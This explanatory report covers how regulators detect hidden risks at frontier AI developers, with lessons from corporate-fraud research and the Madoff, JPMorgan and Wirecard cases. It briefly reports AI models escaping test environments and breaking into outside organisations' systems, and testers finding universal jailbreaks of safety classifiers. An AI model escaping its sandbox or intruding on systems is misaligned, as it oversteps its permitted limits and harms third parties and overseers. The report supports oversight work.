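# How regulators detect concealed unsafe practices inside AI companies

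## What can an AI company know that its regulator does not?

AI companies learn about the dangers of their systems before anyone else does, and they largely decide who else hears of them. Regulators have long faced the same problem with banks, drug makers and airlines, which know more about their own risks than their regulators do. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. In AI, the gap matters most at the frontier developers, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law on the subject sets its own threshold for which firms it covers.

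Public authorities differ in how they can close this information gap. Prosecutors punish violations they can prove, usually well after the event. A supervisor, in the banking sense, monitors a firm continuously and can demand its information whether or not anyone suspects a violation. Most AI developers have not had the kind of supervision that banks have had for generations.

### What the developer holds

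A frontier developer's most important secret is often a model it has not released, which outsiders cannot test. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that every model behind the major chatbots spends months inside the company before release. They added that companies have a commercial reason to keep some models internal for longer, because a firm whose AI speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its rivals.

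The released version of a model also doesn't give a good picture of the version that staff use. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before release or without any release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which researchers use because refusals get in their way. A customer who sees the public chatbot decline a dangerous request therefore can't tell whether the internal version would decline it. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as reading the company's code, starting training runs or directing other AI systems.

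Outsiders also find it hard to reconstruct a company's test results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists safety information that developers could hand over, including the results of safety evaluations with their code and data, and any evidence that a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, but only with its safeguards on. If it gives no dangerous help, the underlying model may lack the ability, or a filter may be hiding it. Outsiders cannot easily judge the filter either. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.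 The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks.

The same paper sets out what a developer could disclose about training and internal use: how long its models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process human experts review, and which uses the company forbids. Examining a finished model would not reveal any of this. Two models could give customers identical answers even if experts had reviewed every change to one model's training process and almost none to the other's. Internal systems also change from week to week, without the numbered versions that a public product needs.

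A company's incident logs include near misses, which leave no injured party to complain. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the public databases of AI incidents recorded tangible harms from deployed systems but not near misses.

A regulator cannot learn of staff objections by examining a company's product. After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager there, sent the board a memo arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Fortune (2024) described the memo the following year. Contracts can stop staff from taking such objections outside the company. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements let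 them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They added that developers had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew with governments. California, New York and the European Union have since imposed stronger obligations.

Companies have good reasons for much of this secrecy. Details of internal use can reveal a company's methods to competitors, and details of safeguards can help attackers evade them. Charnock and colleagues take these worries seriously but think that developers can address most of them by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. Trade secrecy is therefore a much stronger reason not to publish details than not to share them with a regulator who can keep them confidential. But a company may also withhold information because it fears the regulator's disapproval, and secure channels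 don't remove that motive.

### Not knowing, not telling and hiding

When a danger comes to light late, outsiders cannot tell from silence alone whether the firm was unaware of the danger, knew of it but had no duty to disclose it, or hid it.

An AI company can hold a record of an incident without knowing it. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic began on 23 July to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. By the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had believed that the test machines had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. It reached two of the three organisations, and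 neither had noticed the intrusion. This is the company's own account, though it reflects badly on the company, since the evidence had been in its transcripts for about three months.

OpenAI's response to a 2023 hack looks like lawful non-disclosure. *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (Insurance Journal, 2024) says the intruder took details about the design of the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not alert the FBI. They also decided against a public announcement, reasoning that no information about customers or partners had been stolen. American breach-notification laws mostly protect personal data, so they probably did not require OpenAI to disclose the hack, though a press report is not enough to confirm this.

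A firm conceals information when it withholds, disguises or falsifies what it has, either in breach of a duty to disclose it or in answer to someone entitled to ask. Uber, the ride-hailing company, also kept a hack from the public, but it did so while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was questioning it about an earlier breach. Its security chief, Joseph Sullivan, supervised Uber's responses to the FTC and testified under oath, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and of misprision of a felony, the crime of knowing about a felony and hiding it. The charges concerned his attempt to cover up the 2016 hack, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

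The dispute in a real case can be about how to classify it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, in a flawed environment that the models could exploit. These claims remain allegations. They also show that "the firm knew" is ambiguous, because a company may know that a hazard exists and still be unaware, for days or months, that the accident has happened.

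### Four ways of managing what others learn

A firm can keep its regulator uninformed without telling a single lie. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, drew on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries and sorted the practices into four types:

- Information generation: influencing what research people do, and how.
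- Information visibility: controlling what the firm shares, internally as well as externally.
- Perceived information credibility: shaping how others interpret the evidence and how far they trust it.
- Information acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting recognition of the risk.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each type in its account of the tobacco industry, though it does not use this scheme. Cigarette makers influenced the generation of evidence by supporting research organisations that would call for more studies. They limited its visibility by withholding their own research, which confirmed that smoking was harmful. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) says this concealment lasted about fifty years. One executive summed up the attack on the evidence's credibility as "Doubt is our product." To limit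 acknowledgment, the companies lobbied for a single line on the packet saying that smoking may be hazardous, and resisted stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones.

How far the parallel with tobacco companies holds is debatable. Bommasani and colleagues expressly do not attribute those companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have published safety frameworks and spoken in favour of transparency. Ezell and Bucknall claim more narrowly that AI firms often control how evidence of risk is produced and may have incentives to distort it. This control undermines the distinction between ignorance and concealment, because a developer that never tests for a dangerous ability has no result to report or hide and can later say truthfully that it did not know.

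### How a regulator finds out

A regulator can learn of a problem from five sources: mandatory reports, its own inspections, auditors the company pays, insiders, and outsiders such as victims, journalists and rival firms.

Mandatory reports depend on what the company has noticed and how honestly it reports it. SB 53, California's frontier-AI law, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper note that the law provides no independent way to check those summaries against what happens inside the company.

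Inspection relies less on the company's word. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols before a trial begins. Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation instead mostly imposes duties when a product goes on sale. Authorities may have power to demand documents, but they must first know what to ask for and from whom. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular: "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI, but the company had already announced the incident that prompted his investigation.

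Paid auditors bring expertise that the state may lack. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) objects that safety claims are checked largely by the companies themselves or by third-party evaluators they engage, who test the final product. Access makes a great difference to what auditors can find. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But outside firms can also miss problems. Irregular, whose test environment Anthropic was using, overlooked the open internet connection for as long as Anthropic did. A regulator benefits from an auditor's discovery only if the contract or the law lets the auditor pass it on.

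Insiders can see things that auditors may never be shown. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger internally, to a regulator or to the public. Whistleblowing requires someone to recognise the problem, realise that a regulator would care, and accept the risk to their career.

Outsiders need no access to the company, but they depend on visible effects or a leak. The *New York Times* made the 2023 OpenAI hack public. A rival can also help unintentionally, as OpenAI did when its disclosure prompted Anthropic to go back through its own transcripts. These sources offer little protection against a danger that has not yet spread beyond the company.

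The public bodies that receive information from AI companies have quite different powers. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of critical incidents under SB 53, which carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can subpoena and sue companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and comes closest to being a supervisor. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates models for national-security risks before release, by voluntary arrangement with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tests models with the companies' cooperation.

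### The four lags

Whichever route the information takes, the delay between an incident and the regulator's response has four parts. Suppose that on 3 March an unreleased model under test uses a stolen password to enter a supplier's server. An engineer finds the log on 14 April and tells her managers. The company reports the incident to the state on 29 April. An official files the report as routine, but on 8 June a colleague connects it with a complaint from the supplier and treats it as serious. On 6 August the authority orders the company to stop such tests until it has isolated its systems.

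| Lag | Runs from | Runs until | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing lag | the event | the firm becomes aware of it | 3 March to 14 April: 42 days |
| Disclosure lag | the firm's awareness | the regulator hears or finds out | 14 April to 29 April: 15 days |
| Recognition lag | the regulator's receipt of the information | the regulator treats the matter as serious | 29 April to 8 June: 40 days |
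| Action lag | recognition | a measure binds the firm | 8 June to 6 August: 59 days |

The whole process takes 156 days, and the company accounts for 57 of them. The disclosure lag might have run for years if the company had chosen to hide the break-in, and so might the noticing lag, without any dishonesty, if nobody had opened the log. The two lags need different remedies. SB 53 allows 15 days for an incident report and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, so the stricter deadline would shorten the disclosure lag by twelve days here if the clock starts when the company becomes aware. It would not shorten the six weeks in which nobody read the log. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, which is aimed at those weeks.

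People can disagree even about when the disclosure lag began, because a company's employees do not all become aware of a problem at the same time. The engineer knew on 14 April, but her managers might say they only suspected it until lawyers confirmed it two weeks later.

The authority accounts for the other 99 days. It may spend some of that time gathering proof or finding staff who understand the report. Some of the delay may also be forbearance, which is a supervisor's choice not to act on a known problem, or to delay acting.

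## Who uncovers hidden misconduct, and how much is never found?

Nobody has measured how often inspectors, auditors, insiders and outsiders each expose a problem at an AI company. The best substitute is data on corporate fraud, because American shareholders sue so readily after a scandal that court filings give a nearly complete list of the large frauds that have become public.

### Who exposes fraud at large companies

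In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used those filings to trace how 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets came to light between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 lawsuits, kept those against large American firms, and dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, a sum they took as a sign of a weak case. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set the revelation in motion. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not Sherron Watkins, the executive famous for her internal warning.

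The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The other 152 came to light as follows.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
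| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

The order near the top is less certain than it looks from figures given to a decimal place. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, have reasons to stay anonymous, and only five of them visibly exposed a fraud. Dyck and colleagues assigned them another 17 cases because bets against the company had risen abnormally in the months before the news broke. The media's share rises to almost a quarter when each case is weighted by the fines and settlements that followed, presumably because reporters gain most from the biggest scandals.

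The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exposed only ten of the frauds. Industry regulators, such as the agencies that oversee drugs, aviation and energy, exposed twice as many, although policing securities fraud was not their job. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to how hard the information is to get. An agency that already demands a company's records for other purposes can come across a fraud in them, whereas the SEC has to search for it among thousands of listed firms. The comparison is rough because it sets one agency against many, but it suggests that routine access to records can matter more than a mandate to catch offenders.

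Auditors had both access and a mandate, but little to gain from speaking up. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around the time they exposed it, compared with about 15 percent of auditors at companies where another outsider or an employee exposed the fraud. The share of these cases that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent after July 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on auditing and corporate accounts. However, the 24 percent represents only nine cases, and the law coincided with new auditing standards and the Enron scandal, so nobody can tell which of them caused the increase.

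Employees usually know the most about hidden misconduct, but those who report it often damage their careers. In 82 percent of cases where the employee's name became public, that person was dismissed, pushed into resigning or moved to a substantially different job. Most had no prospect of a reward.

These percentages describe only detected frauds. Finding the rest might take a different mix of people, and a fraud that a board stops early may never reach a court. The cases also do not prove concealment in the sense used here, because the companies settled before any verdict and Dyck and colleagues could not separate deliberate deceit from gross negligence or plain mistakes.

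### Tips and audits

A much larger set of cases points even more strongly to insiders. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have handled. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, and no other method, including internal and external audits, exposed more than about 15 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. The typical fraud had lasted a year before anyone detected it.

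The survey is good evidence about how investigators' cases begin, but, as ACFE acknowledges, its data do not represent all frauds. Members choose to take part, and the survey includes only frauds that someone detected and a certified examiner investigated. Companies may also be more likely to call in an investigator after a tip than after an audit finding, which would inflate the share of cases detected by tips. The 2024 edition also reported 43 percent, but a survey that recruits cases the same way each time would repeat any such bias.

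The survey also covers a different kind of wrongdoing from the one that worries an AI regulator. In occupational fraud, people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense, and 90 percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets. The employer is the victim and normally wants to uncover the fraud. But a company that hides a dangerous test result from the state is protecting itself, and its management may not act on a tip. Only 6 percent of the cases involved falsified financial statements, which are closer to hiding a test result.

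The authorities may never learn of misconduct that a company has detected, even when the company is the victim. Organisations referred 54 percent of the cases to law enforcement, and about a third of those that made no referral gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Regulators cannot work out how many frauds remain hidden from the number exposed alone. If investigators expose fraud at 3 percent of firms each year, it could be that 3 percent of firms cheat and investigators catch them all, that 10 percent cheat and investigators catch 30 percent of them, or that 30 percent cheat and investigators catch 10 percent of them.

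The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a general method for this problem in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). He jointly estimated two equations, one for the chance that a violation occurs and one for the chance that an inspector detects it. The method treats a firm with a clean record as either honest or undetected, and assigns a probability to each. To separate violation from detection convincingly, a researcher needs a factor that affects the chance of detection but not the chance of a violation, such as a difference in skill between inspectors.

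The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen raised the chance of detection for hundreds of companies. Andersen was one of the five largest auditors and audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, including Enron. When Enron's accounts came under investigation in October 2001, Andersen's other clients also came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to fear taking on another Enron, while journalists and short sellers looked for the next scandal.

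In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred companies from starting these frauds.

Their calculation begins with the definition of conditional probability. If F means that a firm is committing fraud, then:

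Pr(F) = Pr(F and caught) ÷ Pr(caught | F)

The numerator is the share of all firms that commit fraud and get caught, which anyone can observe. The denominator is the chance of catching a firm that commits fraud, and nobody can observe it directly. Two assumptions allow an estimate. The first is that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other firms before the collapse. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. It follows that:

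Pr(caught | F) = rate of exposed fraud at other firms ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

If Andersen's former clients and the other firms each numbered 1,000, with 90 frauds in each group, intense scrutiny would expose all 90 at the former clients and normal scrutiny would expose 30 at the other firms. An observer who saw only the exposed frauds could divide 30 by 90 and conclude that normal scrutiny catches a third. Dividing the 3 percent of other firms exposed by one third gives the true rate of 9 percent.

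The real data give similar ratios. After excluding clerical errors, Dyck and colleagues counted 168 restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Their published ratio implies that about 51 came from former Andersen clients (14.4 percent of that group) and 117 from the other firms (4.9 percent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detected share of 34 percent. They repeated the calculation with three other measures of misconduct.

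| Measure | Cases exposed | Share detected | Firms involved per year, using that share | Firms involved per year, using 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 21 | 29% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 40% | 41% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Securities-fraud class actions | 63 | 47% | 7.2% | 10.2% |

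The study's preferred estimate is that 33 percent of frauds are detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. It combines restatements and auditor-detected fraud, the two measures on which a new auditor is most likely to find everything. Applying this rate to the class actions gives the study's main result, that about 10 percent of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. The 41 percent figure for restatements is a much weaker charge because it includes misreporting with no serious consequences.

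The 10 percent estimate takes a detection rate for one kind of misconduct and applies it to another. Class actions cover offences that an auditor might never see. For example, when prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices, shareholders sued it for not disclosing where its revenue had come from. Dyck and colleagues argue that the scrutiny of Andersen's clients would have missed many such cases, and that the 47 percent in the table therefore overstates detection. Their argument is plausible, but for a reader who rejects it, the estimate is 7 percent instead of 10.

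In a 2014 draft of the same study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that one in seven large firms was engaged in fraud and that a quarter of fraud was detected. The published version cites statistical models that imply that 10 to 18 percent of firms commit fraud. It also cites a model in which 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6 percent of the manipulation is detected. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what each researcher counts as misconduct.

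### Can Andersen's clients stand for other firms?

The estimate would exaggerate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other firms to begin with. In the invented example, suppose they had committed 120 frauds and all were discovered. The observer would divide 30 by 120, conclude that normal scrutiny catches only a quarter of frauds, and infer that the other firms had committed 120 frauds when they had committed 90.

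Dyck and colleagues looked for such a difference between Andersen's clients and other firms from 1998 to 2000 and found no statistically significant sign of one. Records of exposed fraud are a weak test, because a lax auditor could have had more dishonest clients and caught fewer of them. Two scores built by other researchers are a better test, because they flag suspicious accounts from the figures themselves, whether or not anyone caught the company. On one of them, 32 percent of Andersen's clients crossed the warning threshold, compared with 41 percent of other firms, though the difference disappeared after adjusting for industry and company finances.

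Restatements were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4 percent over the three years, compared with 13.7 percent among other auditors' clients. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it would raise the detected share for restatements from 34 to about 40 percent, which still leaves most misreporting undetected.

In 2004 to 2006, once the extra attention had faded, former Andersen clients restated their accounts and faced SEC enforcement about as often as other firms. If these companies had simply been more prone to misconduct, the gap should have persisted. Class actions remained more frequent among them, but the difference could have been due to chance.

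Andersen also had a different mix of clients, with more utilities and telecommunications firms and fewer banks. The researchers removed one industry at a time and judged the results substantially unchanged. That is fair for restatements, where the detected share stays between 31 and 37 percent. But for auditor-detected fraud, removing communications and transport raises the detected share from 29 to 59 percent. That measure is based on only 21 cases, and the published ratio implies that seven of them were at former Andersen clients, so a few companies can change the result a lot.

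The second assumption does less harm when it fails, because the error makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low. Some frauds surely survived the scrutiny, and by one estimate about a quarter of the clients followed their old audit partner to a new firm. If the scrutiny had exposed only 60 of the 90 frauds in the invented example, the observer would have put detection at one half and missed a third of the fraud. Enron also made investigators more alert at every other company, which narrows the gap between the groups and lowers the estimate further. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound.

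The estimate is a lower bound only if the new auditors applied the same standards as the old ones. A nervous auditor may insist on correcting accounts that another would reasonably have accepted. Some of the extra restatements would then reflect stricter judgment rather than hidden misconduct, and the normal detection rate would be higher than one third. Comparing the two groups cannot rule this out.

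Even if the estimate is sound, it may not hold elsewhere, because it describes large American firms around 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms had taken full effect. Among smaller firms, the same method gives a detected share of 42 percent for restatements but 29 percent for class actions, perhaps because lawyers have less to gain from suing smaller firms. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck speculated that the ratio would be similar in Canada.

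### Why no such figure exists for AI developers

Frontier AI developers are too few to estimate the prevalence of hidden violations this way. Dyck and colleagues needed a sample of 2,757 companies to get 21 frauds detected by auditors. With only ten developers, one more or one fewer hidden violation would change the estimate by ten percentage points.

No event has put some developers under intense scrutiny while sparing others for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic's search of its test records after OpenAI's disclosure was not such an event, because Anthropic itself chose to search and decided what to look for, and no comparable group of developers carried on as before. If a scandal makes everyone more watchful, researchers have no comparison group. They would also have to agree on what to count, and AI companies have no equivalent of the accounting rules that define a misstatement.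 The one-third estimate for corporate fraud therefore can't be used to estimate how much misconduct at AI companies is never found, although it is a good reason not to treat an absence of known violations as evidence of compliance.

A single AI developer has enough test runs for a regulator to estimate how much the company's own monitoring misses in the records it keeps. The regulator could draw a random sample of those runs, examine each one closely, and compare the incidents it found with those the company had already identified. This method would miss anything the company had deleted, left out of the sample or never recorded.

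## How have firms deceived supervisors who were looking?

A regulator who samples a company's records still depends on the company to supply honest ones. Bernard Madoff, JPMorgan Chase, Wirecard and Volkswagen all misled officials who were already asking them questions. They used different methods, but in each case evidence from outside the firm could have exposed the deception or eventually did.

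### Madoff's invented trades

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known New York brokerage and an investment business for individuals, charities and pension funds. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme that paid departing clients with other clients' deposits. He hid this by sending out statements that listed trades he had never made. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, estimates investors' losses at $64 billion, including the fictitious profits on their statements. They lost roughly $20 billion in cash.

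The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, spent much of 2009 finding out why the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. He explained the results at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Oversight of the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme* (2010).

SEC staff carried out three examinations and two investigations connected with Madoff's investment business. In 2004 and 2005, two teams from different offices had examinations open at the same time without knowing about each other. One team found out from Madoff, who said he had already given their colleagues the information they wanted. Both teams were looking mainly for front-running, or trading ahead of a client's order to profit from the price change it will cause. According to Kotz, Madoff encouraged this focus to keep them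 from asking whether the trades existed.

Madoff was often the examiners' only contact at the firm. He sat with junior examiners for hours a day, dropped names, told them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman, and became aggressive when they asked for documents he didn't want to hand over. When the examiners caught him in contradictions, they asked him to explain and accepted his explanations.

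Kotz counted six substantive complaints to the SEC about Madoff, some of which arrived more than once, and two articles from 2001 that questioned how Madoff's returns could be so steady.

| Date | What the complaint told the SEC |
|---|---|
| June 1992 | An unregistered company was offering "100-percent safe" investments with high and very consistent returns |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment analyst, argued that Madoff was a fraud; the 2005 version listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" |
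| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff traded options in the volume he claimed, and noted that his returns had borne no relation to the stock market for over ten years |
| April 2004 | Emails inside another registered firm, which SEC examiners came across, explained step by step why Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading |
| October 2005 | An anonymous informant suspected a sophisticated, long-running scheme "on a massive scale" |
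| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" warned of a major scandal, and the second time added that Madoff kept two sets of records |

Markopolos had no inside knowledge and worked out the fraud by analysing Madoff's claims. The SEC's Boston office found his complaint convincing and sent it to New York, where Madoff was based, with a personal email from one head of office to the other. The New York enforcement staff discounted it because he was not an insider and had mentioned a bounty, which made them think he was after money. Markopolos had set out two scenarios, front-running and a Ponzi scheme. Kotz pointed out that he could have earned a bounty only for front-running, which he had called unlikely. If he had been motivated by the reward, he would have argued that front-running was the more likely scenario.

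Kotz's outside experts told him that the most important step in investigating a suspected Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. The SEC came close to doing this four times. One examination team drafted a letter asking NASD, FINRA's predecessor, for trading data, but never sent it because the data would take too long to review. During the other examination, the institution Madoff said he used to clear his trades told an assistant director that his account had shown no transactions in the period in question. The assistant director neither followed up nor told the examiners. Enforcement staff later learned from NASD that Madoff had held no options on a certain date, but took no further steps. They also drafted a letter to the European firms he claimed to trade with, but decided not to send it.

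The fear of too much data was mistaken, because someone who is not trading leaves very few records to review. Kotz (2009) described in written testimony how the Inspector General's office obtained records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository for American securities, and from other bodies that process trades. When his staff compared these records with the customer statements, they immediately saw that Madoff's brokerage held some securities, but far fewer than he was reporting to clients. Madoff told the Inspector General that he had expected to be caught in 2006, when SEC staff asked for his DTC account number.

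Madoff confessed in December 2008, when the financial crisis led clients to ask for more money than he had. No regulator had caught him in the sixteen and a half years since the first complaint. Most of that delay was recognition lag, since the SEC had the information but failed to see what it meant. Kotz blamed inexperience, narrow instructions, too much trust in a prominent man, and supervisors who wanted to finish and move on to the next firm. Corruption does not seem to explain the failure, as the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any financial or other improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff who examined him.

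### JPMorgan's missing figures

Unlike Madoff, JPMorgan Chase had real trades and losses, and it kept its supervisor from understanding them mostly by omitting information. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The positions of one trader, Bruno Iksil, grew so large that others in the market called him the "London Whale".

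*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the fullest official account of the bank's 2012 trading losses. The face value of JPMorgan's credit derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

JPMorgan's main supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency that had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. The subcommittee found that the bank omitted the portfolio's results from its routine reports to the OCC and did not tell the agency when the portfolio tripled in size. When examiners asked for information, the bank reassured them in general terms and gave them combined figures that did not show the portfolio separately. In January 2012, the bank told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio.

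The bank also changed how it measured risk. Banks use a figure called value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but the worst few days. In January the Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit on this figure. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new model, which cut the office's reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their bets. The switch may not have been intended to deceive, because the bank's own model reviewers had approved the new model and some staff thought the old one overstated the risk. But the office had pressed for approval while it was over the limit, and the bank later found errors in the new calculation and went back to the old model in May.

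The traders hid losses more directly through their valuations. These credit derivatives have no single public price, only a range between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. The office had normally used a price near the middle. In early 2012 the traders began to choose prices nearer the end of the range that favoured them. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but midpoint prices would have shown losses of at least $593 million.

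The OCC had several warnings. The bank had disclosed the limit breaches and the change of model in its reports, but examiners investigated neither, and they failed to notice when expected reports did not arrive. In early April, newspapers wrote about the Whale's huge positions. A week later, the bank's chief financial officer told investors that regulators regularly received information about those positions, which the subcommittee found to be untrue.

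JPMorgan had no control over how the firms on the other side of its trades valued them, whatever it told the OCC. Those firms demanded more collateral, assets that one party hands over as security when a trade moves against it. The disputed sums reached $690 million at one point. In May a senior risk officer ordered the Chief Investment Office to use prices from an independent service, as the bank's trading division did, and the disputes ended. JPMorgan announced a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May and in July cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

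About fifteen weeks passed between JPMorgan's change of model and its announcement, far less time than Madoff's clients had to wait. The supervisor probably had little to do with the difference. Each of JPMorgan's trades had a counterparty with money at stake and its own valuation, but Madoff invented his trades, so there was no counterparty to complain.

### Wirecard's bank accounts and its critics

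Wirecard, a German payments company, used false records, as Madoff did, and also persuaded the authorities that the people questioning its records were the wrongdoers. It reported large profits from partner companies in Asia that supposedly processed payments on its behalf. It claimed that a trustee held the proceeds in bank accounts, later in the Philippines. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020 after revealing that €1.9 billion was missing from its accounts.

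Germany divided responsibility for checking company accounts between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organisation, examined them first. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, could take over if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had serious doubts about FREP's work. In February 2019 BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts, and FREP was still doing so when the company collapsed sixteen months later.

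Wirecard told the authorities that it was the victim of speculators spreading lies to drive down its share price. The *Financial Times* had questioned its accounts since 2015. In January 2019 the newspaper reported, based on documents from an insider, that staff in Singapore were suspected of forging contracts. Munich prosecutors then told BaFin that Wirecard claimed to face extortion over negative news coverage. On 18 February BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation.

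BaFin had some reason to investigate. Wirecard's shares had fallen sharply after the articles, and some traders had bet against the company shortly before publication. Traders can misuse an allegation by trading on it in advance, even if it is true. BaFin had not simply dismissed the reports either, since it asked FREP to check the accounts. But by imposing the ban, BaFin treated the critics as a danger to the market before anyone had established whether they were right, and investors could easily read the ban as a sign that the regulator trusted the company. Because the short sellers stood to gain from a lower share price and Wirecard from a higher one, there was reason to check both the sellers' evidence and the company's accounts. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

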